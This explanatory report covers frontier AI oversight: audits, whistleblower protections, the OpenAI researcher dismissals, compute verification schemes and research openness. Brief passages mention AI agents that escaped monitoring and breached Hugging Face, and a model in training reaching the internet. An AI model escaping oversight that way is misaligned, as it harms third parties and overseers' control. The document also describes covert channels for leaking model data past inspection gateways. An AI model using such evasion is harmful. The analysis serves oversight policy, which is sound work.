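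More people will not be enough if the methods are poor. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a single model to a system of several agents makes the results less reliable. "It's a mess," she said. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also finds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even without a perfect test of the model, an audit can still establish whether a company followed its own procedures.

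Accreditation would help customers and regulators identify competent auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, because careless firms can otherwise undercut careful ones. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured them, but the concern about price is sound. Customers who cannot tell a good audit from a bad one have reason to choose the bad one, which is cheaper and usually more favourable. Accreditation offers only weak protection against a failure like Enron, however, because Enron's auditor, Andersen, had every credential it needed.

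Auditors also lack an agreed standard. They can check a company against its own framework, but OpenAI has two, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code. According to Not For Private Gain, the Frontier Governance Framework is weaker. It mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, and it provides only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. An auditor who used it might approve practices that fall short of the Preparedness Framework, especially on internal models. OpenAI has backed two California bills that could help, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

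### Box-ticking and who supervises the auditors

When a standard is detailed, companies know exactly what auditors will check and can work on passing the check instead of reducing the risk. Standards also take years to revise, while AI systems change within months.

In one test of its new monitoring, OpenAI replayed the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that OpenAI has closed that gap in its monitoring. But its engineers already knew how the attack had worked, and the next agents may try something else. The test could become a formality if an auditor repeated it every year, because OpenAI could keep passing while new weaknesses appeared.

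Security testers avoid this by searching for unexpected ways in, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. Auditors could combine a short list of fixed requirements, which make companies comparable, with open-ended attacks that the company cannot prepare for. OpenAI provided better evidence in September through an unplanned test, when a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

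A supervisor could check whether auditors do this work properly. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can penalise them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar nonprofit for AI, whose standards would need government approval. The nonprofit could give a second team the same access as the original auditors and have it repeat part of the audit. Auditors who expected this check would have a strong reason not to overlook anything the second team might find.

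The supervisor could itself come under the influence of the industry or a government. Brundage and colleagues propose filling much of its board with people from outside AI and auditing, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. They also acknowledge that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest after two decades of reform. Even so, supervision addresses Andersen's failure more directly than the other remedies, because accreditation would not have stopped a licensed firm from ignoring problems and pooled funding would not reveal that it had.

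Creating a supervisor with the power to inspect auditors' files and punish auditors requires a law, but pooled funding could start sooner. The six signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they could use those meetings to set up a common fund and let an outside body assign their next auditors.

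## Employees who report concerns

Auditors and government agencies depend heavily on what a company shows them, and its employees may know what it left out. For example, if a developer wrongly decides that SB 53 does not require it to report an incident, its staff may be the only people who can tell the state. Employees may also notice a problem months before the next report or audit.

Suppose an engineer discovers that nobody has been monitoring a group of AI agents and that the team's manager does not want to fix this. The engineer could go to someone more senior, report the problem confidentially to an authority, tell an outside evaluator or talk to the press. An internal report keeps secrets inside the company but relies on people who may be at fault. An authority may have the power to investigate but lack the expertise. An evaluator would probably understand the problem but could not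 order anyone to fix it. Publicity puts the most pressure on the company, but nobody can take it back if the engineer was wrong. American law protects some reports to managers and authorities, but an employee who talks to an evaluator or a journalist has little protection.

### The open letter of June 2024

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

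On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that until governments oversaw AI companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them accountable. But confidentiality agreements allowed employees to raise concerns only with the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't solve this, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. A company that had careless security for a dangerous model, for instance, might not have broken any law.

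The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

1. Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay or equity that the person has already earned.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
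4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the most contentious, because employees would have to decide for themselves whether the other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that people should try an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). A company hotline only partly meets the second request, which asked for a process that also reached regulators and independent experts.

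### What SB 53 protects

California already had a whistleblower law for employees in every industry, but it covers only reports of what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking. SB 53 gave AI developers new legal duties, so that law now protects any employee who reports that a company has ignored its own safety framework, failed to report a critical safety incident or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this wider range of reportable problems as SB 53's major success.

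SB 53 also protects some reports of dangers that break no law, as the 2024 signatories wanted. Only "covered employees" get this protection, and the text on FindLaw defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would almost certainly qualify, an engineer who secures model weights might, and a salesperson who overheard something alarming probably would not. Contractors don't qualify, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

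The danger must also reach SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that it does, but it is hard to predict whether a flaw could kill more than 50 people, as the threshold requires, or only 40. LawAI contrasts this with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

A covered employee can take such a warning to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Cal OES is not on this list, so an employee who used its portal to report a danger that broke no law might have no protection against dismissal.

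Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law's whistleblower section (also on FindLaw) requires them to give the person who made a report monthly updates and to tell directors and officers about reports every quarter, though they need not tell anyone whom the report accuses. Employees may still be identifiable in practice, because only a few people may know about a particular problem and, as LawAI notes, the law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who reported it.

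If the case reaches court, the rules of proof favour the employee, who has to show only that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the company's action would discourage other employees from reporting concerns. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $500 million, so a lawsuit by the employee is a bigger deterrent.

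### The federal bill and the EU directive

No federal law specifically protects people who report dangers from AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. The act could help Anthropic's staff once the company's shares are publicly traded, but only if a safety problem also involved something like misleading investors.

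Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of these:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI

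An employee could report a danger that was not catastrophic, and could report badly protected model weights before anyone stole them. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back and twice the lost pay, with interest. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

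Supporters of the bill have found several weaknesses in it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond" because an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could defend itself by pointing to a token response. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, although states have passed most of the AI rules an employee might want to enforce. It does not mention visas, so an employee whose right to stay in the country depends on the job would still take a large risk by reporting a concern.

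Staff of outside evaluators would probably not qualify. If a METR researcher found that a developer had misrepresented test results to a regulator, the bill would not clearly protect the researcher, who works for METR and not for the developer. Narrow definitions have excluded whistleblowers before. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

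The EU adopted a general whistleblower directive in 2019, and the AI Act applies it to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff, and LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, it extends to family members. It protects only reports about breaches of law, but this limit matters less than in the United States because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignored a serious danger would probably be breaking the law. EU countries apply the directive through national laws, so it would be of little use to someone dismissed in San Francisco.

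| Whom the employee tells | California law | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal channel | Protects reports of lawbreaking, and covered employees' reports of catastrophic danger | Protects | Protects reports of breaches |
| An authority | Same, but only the attorney general or a federal authority for danger that breaks no law | Protects, including reports to Congress | Protects reports of breaches |
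| An outside evaluator | No specific protection | No specific protection | No specific protection |
| The press or public | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | Protects in some cases, such as imminent danger or after an authority has failed to act |

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The lack of protection for employees who talk to evaluators became a practical concern around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

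OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the violations were repeated and went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not explain it.

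Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. METR declined to comment.

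Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. She too doubted that the email access was the real reason for her dismissal.

Part of the dispute may be about what counts as sensitive. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* mentions the researchers' statement that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, counts internal discussions and details of safety systems as confidential information, along with trade secrets. Balesni could therefore have broken a rule about confidential information without sharing any intellectual property. Even then, the rule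 may have been unclear, or OpenAI might not have enforced it against a less outspoken employee.

Earlier disputes have made outsiders suspicious. Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Such disputes help explain why many people believed the researchers, but they are weak evidence about what happened in October.

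### What the law would protect

If OpenAI's account is correct and complete, SB 53 would not help the three researchers. The law does not stop a company from dismissing people for breaking its rules on information, as long as the dismissal is unconnected with a protected report.

SB 53 might not help Balesni and Korbak even if OpenAI dismissed them only for talking to METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor someone at OpenAI with the power to investigate. An employee could tell METR something true and important, reveal no trade secrets, and still have no claim under the whistleblower section. Korbak might argue that OpenAI had authorised the conversations, but that would be a dispute about his job and the company's rules.

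Korbak would have a better case if he could show that his internal warnings contributed to the dismissal. He was a safety researcher, so he was probably a covered employee, and SB 53 protects warnings to managers. He would need reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitoring created a specific danger on a catastrophic scale, or that OpenAI had broken SB 53, for instance by failing to follow its published framework. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, by giving the court evidence of what he did rather than citing an unexplained "breach of trust".

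The proposed federal act would make that case easier by removing the catastrophic threshold, although Korbak would also have to address whether OpenAI had responded appropriately. The act would not protect the conversations with METR. A law could fix this by naming approved evaluators as protected recipients for matters within their assessment.

### Leaks, false alarms and trust

OpenAI's warning about leaks is reasonable, since a description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker as much as a regulator. But the warning is a much stronger argument against unrestricted publication than against a confidential report to an official. Even the 2024 signatories wanted staff to protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Officials who receive confidential reports must be able to keep them secret and understand them. They may also lack the authority to act.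 LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve a violation of the law, so an employee could follow the rules exactly without prompting any action.

Employees can also be wrong. The engineer who thought the agents were unmonitored might not know that another team was monitoring them. An authority could check with the company before acting, while a newspaper story might do damage before anyone corrected it. The reasonable-cause test protects employees who make honest mistakes but not those who make wild guesses. But SB 53 applies the test inconsistently. A covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation, so the company could fire someone for an honest report based on weak evidence if it worked out who had made it. Good faith should be enough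 to protect employees who report internally, because the company can easily check their reports and no secret has been disclosed outside it.

The effect on teams is harder to assess. OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", and researchers may well speak less freely if they think a colleague will pass on a half-formed idea. Dismissals can also damage trust. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups.

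The three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research makes clear that employees cannot discuss anything of substance with Apollo in confidence unless the company has approved them.

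## Checking development through computing hardware

Training a frontier model requires many specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Companies can forbid their staff to talk to outsiders, so chips are useful as evidence of AI development that depends less on anyone's willingness to speak. Governments may need such evidence most, because the United States and China are unlikely to restrain their own AI research based only on each other's promises.

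### Why compute is easier to observe than ideas

Large numbers of chips are harder to hide than algorithms. A researcher can memorise an algorithmic secret and take it to another company, but 100,000 chips fill a large building and draw about 100 megawatts of power. Only a few firms can make the chips. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that three firms make the fast memory these chips need and one, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore count new chips as they were made.

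Finding chips that have already been sold is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites, so a government with access to sales and electricity records could presumably find many more.

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can estimate how long a training run would take there:

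T = C / (N × p × u)

C is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips, p is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and u is the share of that capacity the run uses. The H100, a common Nvidia chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, on 100,000 of these chips at 40% use would take T = 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

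| Change to the run | Operations | Chips | Power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days |
| A tenth of the chips | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days |
| A hundredth of the chips | 10²⁶ | 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years |
| Algorithms 3 times as efficient | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 100,000 | 100 MW | 10 days |
| Algorithms 60 times as efficient | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,670 | 1.7 MW | 29 days |

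A developer with fewer chips needs a smaller building and less power but has to work for longer, which gives inspectors more chances to find it. Better algorithms reduce the total compute needed, so the developer can finish sooner, use fewer chips or do some of both. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the top of that range, a run that needs a huge data centre today would fit in an ordinary commercial building a year later.

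### Shavit's scheme

Knowing that a site could have trained a large model does not tell inspectors whether it did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early scheme for finding out. (Chinchilla was a language model.) It has five steps:

1. **Register:** Chipmakers and governments keep track of who owns each chip.
2. **Record:** At random moments, software built into the chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. It also stores a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the snapshot.
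3. **Declare:** The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. **Inspect:** Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. **Recompute:** The two sides test whether the declared training would really have produced the model in the snapshots, without showing the inspectors the model or its data.

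The snapshots have to come at random times because otherwise the developer could load a declared model just before each one. A developer who trained a secret model would have hashes that didn't match any declared run.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose 10,000 of a country's million chips are working on a run that has already passed the agreed limit, and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average. After 30 days, about 95% of those 10,000 chips would hold evidence, which is 0.95% of the country's chips. Inspectors who checked 240 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that held evidence.

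Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips worldwide, and doubling that number would roughly double the inspectors needed if everything else stayed the same.

The scheme was a design with several unsolved problems. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat those features on newer ones. Nobody, even with access to the chips, had a reliable way to tell AI training from other scientific computing. Two runs with the same data and settings may also give slightly different results, so an honest developer could fail the last step.

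### What exists in 2026

Parts of such a system now work, but nobody has put them together.

| Step | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Register and locate chips | In limited commercial use; no worldwide register |
| Declare their use | Proposed |
| Inspect sites | Possible now, but no international agreement provides for it |
| Record snapshots on the chip | Proposed |
| Record network traffic | Small prototypes; a design for whole data centres |
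| Recompute samples | Small prototypes |

Location checks are the most developed hardware checks, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool verifies which chips a data centre has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 processors, about 0.5% of the number Epoch AI counts worldwide. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool.

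A chip's reported location could be false, so engineers have also tested a check based on the speed of signals. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and the chip replies with proof of its identity. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, so a chip in Beijing could not appear to be in Malaysia.

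Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The industry's trade association had called the requirements potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). By December 4, congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, which still had to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*.

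Location checks do not reveal what a chip is doing. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras with existing technology, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. To learn how the operator uses the chips, inspectors could add up the declared work they have verified and compare the total with what the site could have done. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) call this compute accounting and think, with medium confidence, that it could be ready within a year.

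Even a small error in accounting for computation can hide a large training run. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization perform about 10²⁶ operations. If the operator can account for 90% of that, the missing 10% is still about 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk. The inspectors may also be wrong about the utilization rate u. If the chips really ran at 45%, the site could have done another 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations that the inspectors' estimate would miss. Even honest developers may understate the operations performed, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ operations may actually take 1.5 × 10²⁵.

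Traffic records would provide a separate check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would hash all the traffic and send the inspecting country only the hashes. Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. With 3,200 challenges, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand. Each side could watch the other's equipment through fibres that split the light signal, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other had made.

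Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. They also found that an operator can hide messages in the tiny variations between one run of a model and the next, which is a serious gap in the design. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for doing so.

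Engineers are now testing some of the components. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that records traffic and recomputes samples on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing has set up H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to defeat, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes. Both projects are far smaller than a 100,000-chip data centre.

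*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends using six independent methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The three technical methods are security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. These need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expected that determined states could get around the technical methods until engineers had made substantial progress. The 2026 prototypes begin that work, but none has been shown to work against a hostile government.

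### Chips that enforce the rules

Hardware could also prevent violations. Proposals include chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence, limits on how fast chips can exchange data, and remote kill switches. Nvidia set a modest precedent by using built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its processors. The Chip Security Act would only cover locating chips, but Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

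Such controls would create a new danger, because whoever issued the licences, or a hacker who stole the keys, could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would prevent one government from acting alone, but it might let a violator's ally block a justified shutdown. Countries can verify a good deal without giving anyone this power, so it makes sense to develop the checks first.

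### An inspectorate or direct inspection?

Nuclear arms control offers two models for checking countries that do not trust each other. In the first, an international agency such as the IAEA inspects them all. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) points to the agency's record of detecting violations, including undeclared facilities in Iran and false declarations by North Korea. But detection did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that AI develops quickly compared with diplomacy.

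China might not join an AI agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an agency of American allies more likely, partly because the US government would worry about Chinese espionage. Such an agency could develop standards and practise inspections, but it could not check China, the country its members would worry about most.

Under the second model, rivals inspect each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. Under Plan A, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, each country would regulate its own AI companies, and the other countries would verify what those companies were doing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the proposal assumes that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries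 could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The comparison with START is limited because an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, while someone who checks what a data centre is computing may learn valuable secrets. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, also objects to calling the system "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how to make compute visible but has no procedure for deciding what to do about it.

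Direct inspection still seems the better place to start, because the United States and China do most of the frontier work and each would have a strong reason to look hard for cheating by the other. An agency could be added later to inspect other countries and settle disputes. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) draws on both models, combining national intelligence with inspections of suspicious sites. The IAEA already works partly this way. It requested a special inspection in North Korea after member states gave it intelligence.

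Some of this checking could begin without a treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that a country can use alone, such as intelligence gathering, from those that require access to another country's sites or agreement about its hardware. The United States and China are far from such an agreement. Their presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that those talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices, not a negotiation over arms control.

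### Hidden sites and scattered training

A country could declare most of its chips and hide the rest, and small hidden sites would be harder to spot than large ones. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has cooling towers that look too large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

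Those results assume that nobody is trying to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, and they estimate that around a million chips have no traceable owner. But a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 289 days to complete the 10²⁶ run. Builders, electricity suppliers and staff would know something about the site, and informants and intelligence agencies would have most of a year to find it.

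A developer could instead divide the run among many small sites. The chips would then spend more time waiting for data from one another, which would lower u. If u fell from 40% to 10%, 100 sites with 1,000 chips each would take about 116 days instead of 29. That is slow but practical, and researchers keep publishing ways to reduce the delay. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although a skilled developer might disguise that traffic.

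### Research that needs few chips

Hardware checks reveal least about research itself. A team can test a more efficient training method on a small model without approaching any limit, and its discovery may make everyone's later training runs harder to detect. Barnett would restrict some of this research and regularly interview the fairly small group of people who can advance the frontier. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, because governments would be questioning scientists about their ideas. Governments would also have to be confident that a rival had no secret programme. The interviews would achieve little once AI systems could do the research.

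A related problem is that running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. If a treaty limited training but let companies run existing models freely, a company could set thousands of copies to work on better algorithms. METR's findings on AI research at Anthropic suggest that this is not a remote possibility.

Inspectors might confirm that a data centre ran only approved models, but an approved model could still do prohibited research. Someone would have to examine the work to distinguish that research from ordinary programming. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed would not solve this, because the result of months of research may fit in a very small file. They calculate that an operator could leak about 1,000 bits a day just by faking hardware failures. At that rate, a 10-kilobyte description of a new algorithm would take 80 days to leak.

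### The closing window

Barnett argued in August 2026 that, because of these difficulties, governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. Governments can restrain AI through hardware only if they can find most of the chips and if dangerous models need many of them. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips more widely, while better algorithms and training split across locations reduce the need for large sites. Some of these changes are almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can erase knowledge of an efficient algorithm, and a country that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy.

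Barnett also argues that there may be no warning before it is too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. He therefore wants governments to act early by:

- finding existing chips and requiring tamper-resistant location checks on new ones
- keeping chip production in a few places
- paying for better monitoring technology
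- requiring companies to report their models' abilities
- negotiating with China

None of these measures would stop AI development, and Barnett thinks their cost would be small compared with the value of keeping the option open.

The claim that some losses are permanent is convincing, but it is much less clear how soon they will happen. A site with 1,000 H100s would need eight years for the 10²⁶ run. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same site could get an equivalent result in about 11 months. If they became 60 times as efficient each year, it would need 48 days after just one year. Any estimate of when the window will close therefore depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which experts disagree about.

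Some of the proposed measures would also have greater drawbacks than Barnett suggests. He would limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from cloud companies, which would give a few large companies more control over who can do AI research. Keeping chip production concentrated is also difficult, because US export restrictions give China a strong reason to build its own chips.

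A pause could create new dangers if countries kept adding chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to Kokotajlo's proposal, which would halt software progress from about 2030 while total compute grew roughly a hundredfold by 2033. If the deal then collapsed, development could speed up far more suddenly than before. With 100 times the computing capacity, the 29-day run would take about seven hours, so monthly inspections would come much too late.

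The case for developing the checks is stronger than the case for any particular treaty, because the checks take years to build and test. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that even a US government project to build AGI include a team working on verification. The checks could be used sooner to enforce export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing remote video inspections and signal-delay checks on exported chips, partly as preparation for international agreements. If smugglers find a way around these methods, engineers can fix the weakness before a treaty depends on them.

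## How open AGI research should be

Every form of oversight requires a developer to reveal information that may also help competitors, thieves or attackers. Whether a disclosure is worth the risk depends on what the developer reveals and to whom.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A developer can disclose its models' capabilities, the evidence about their safety, its algorithmic secrets or the model weights.

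| Disclosure | Who gains | Who might be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Governments, hospitals and others who need to prepare defences; rivals who want to know where they stand | The public, if rivals cut precautions to catch up |
| Safety evidence | Regulators, users and other developers with the same faults | People whom an attacker could reach through a weakness that nobody has fixed yet |
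| Algorithmic secrets | Academic researchers, smaller companies and foreign rivals | The developer, which loses its advantage; the public, if covert projects become cheaper |
| Model weights | Researchers and businesses that want to study or adapt the model | Victims of anyone who misuses it |

A developer can correct a misleading report, but it can't recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to ignore its safeguards. A published algorithm can't be recalled either, although a rival still needs chips to use it.

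In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and an organisation's goals was probably good, but that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race to build advanced AI. A company six months ahead of its rivals could spend three months on extra safety tests and still finish first. If publishing its methods cut that lead to two months, running the same tests would let a rival finish first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

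### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

The best-known argument against openness about capabilities comes from a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
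3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
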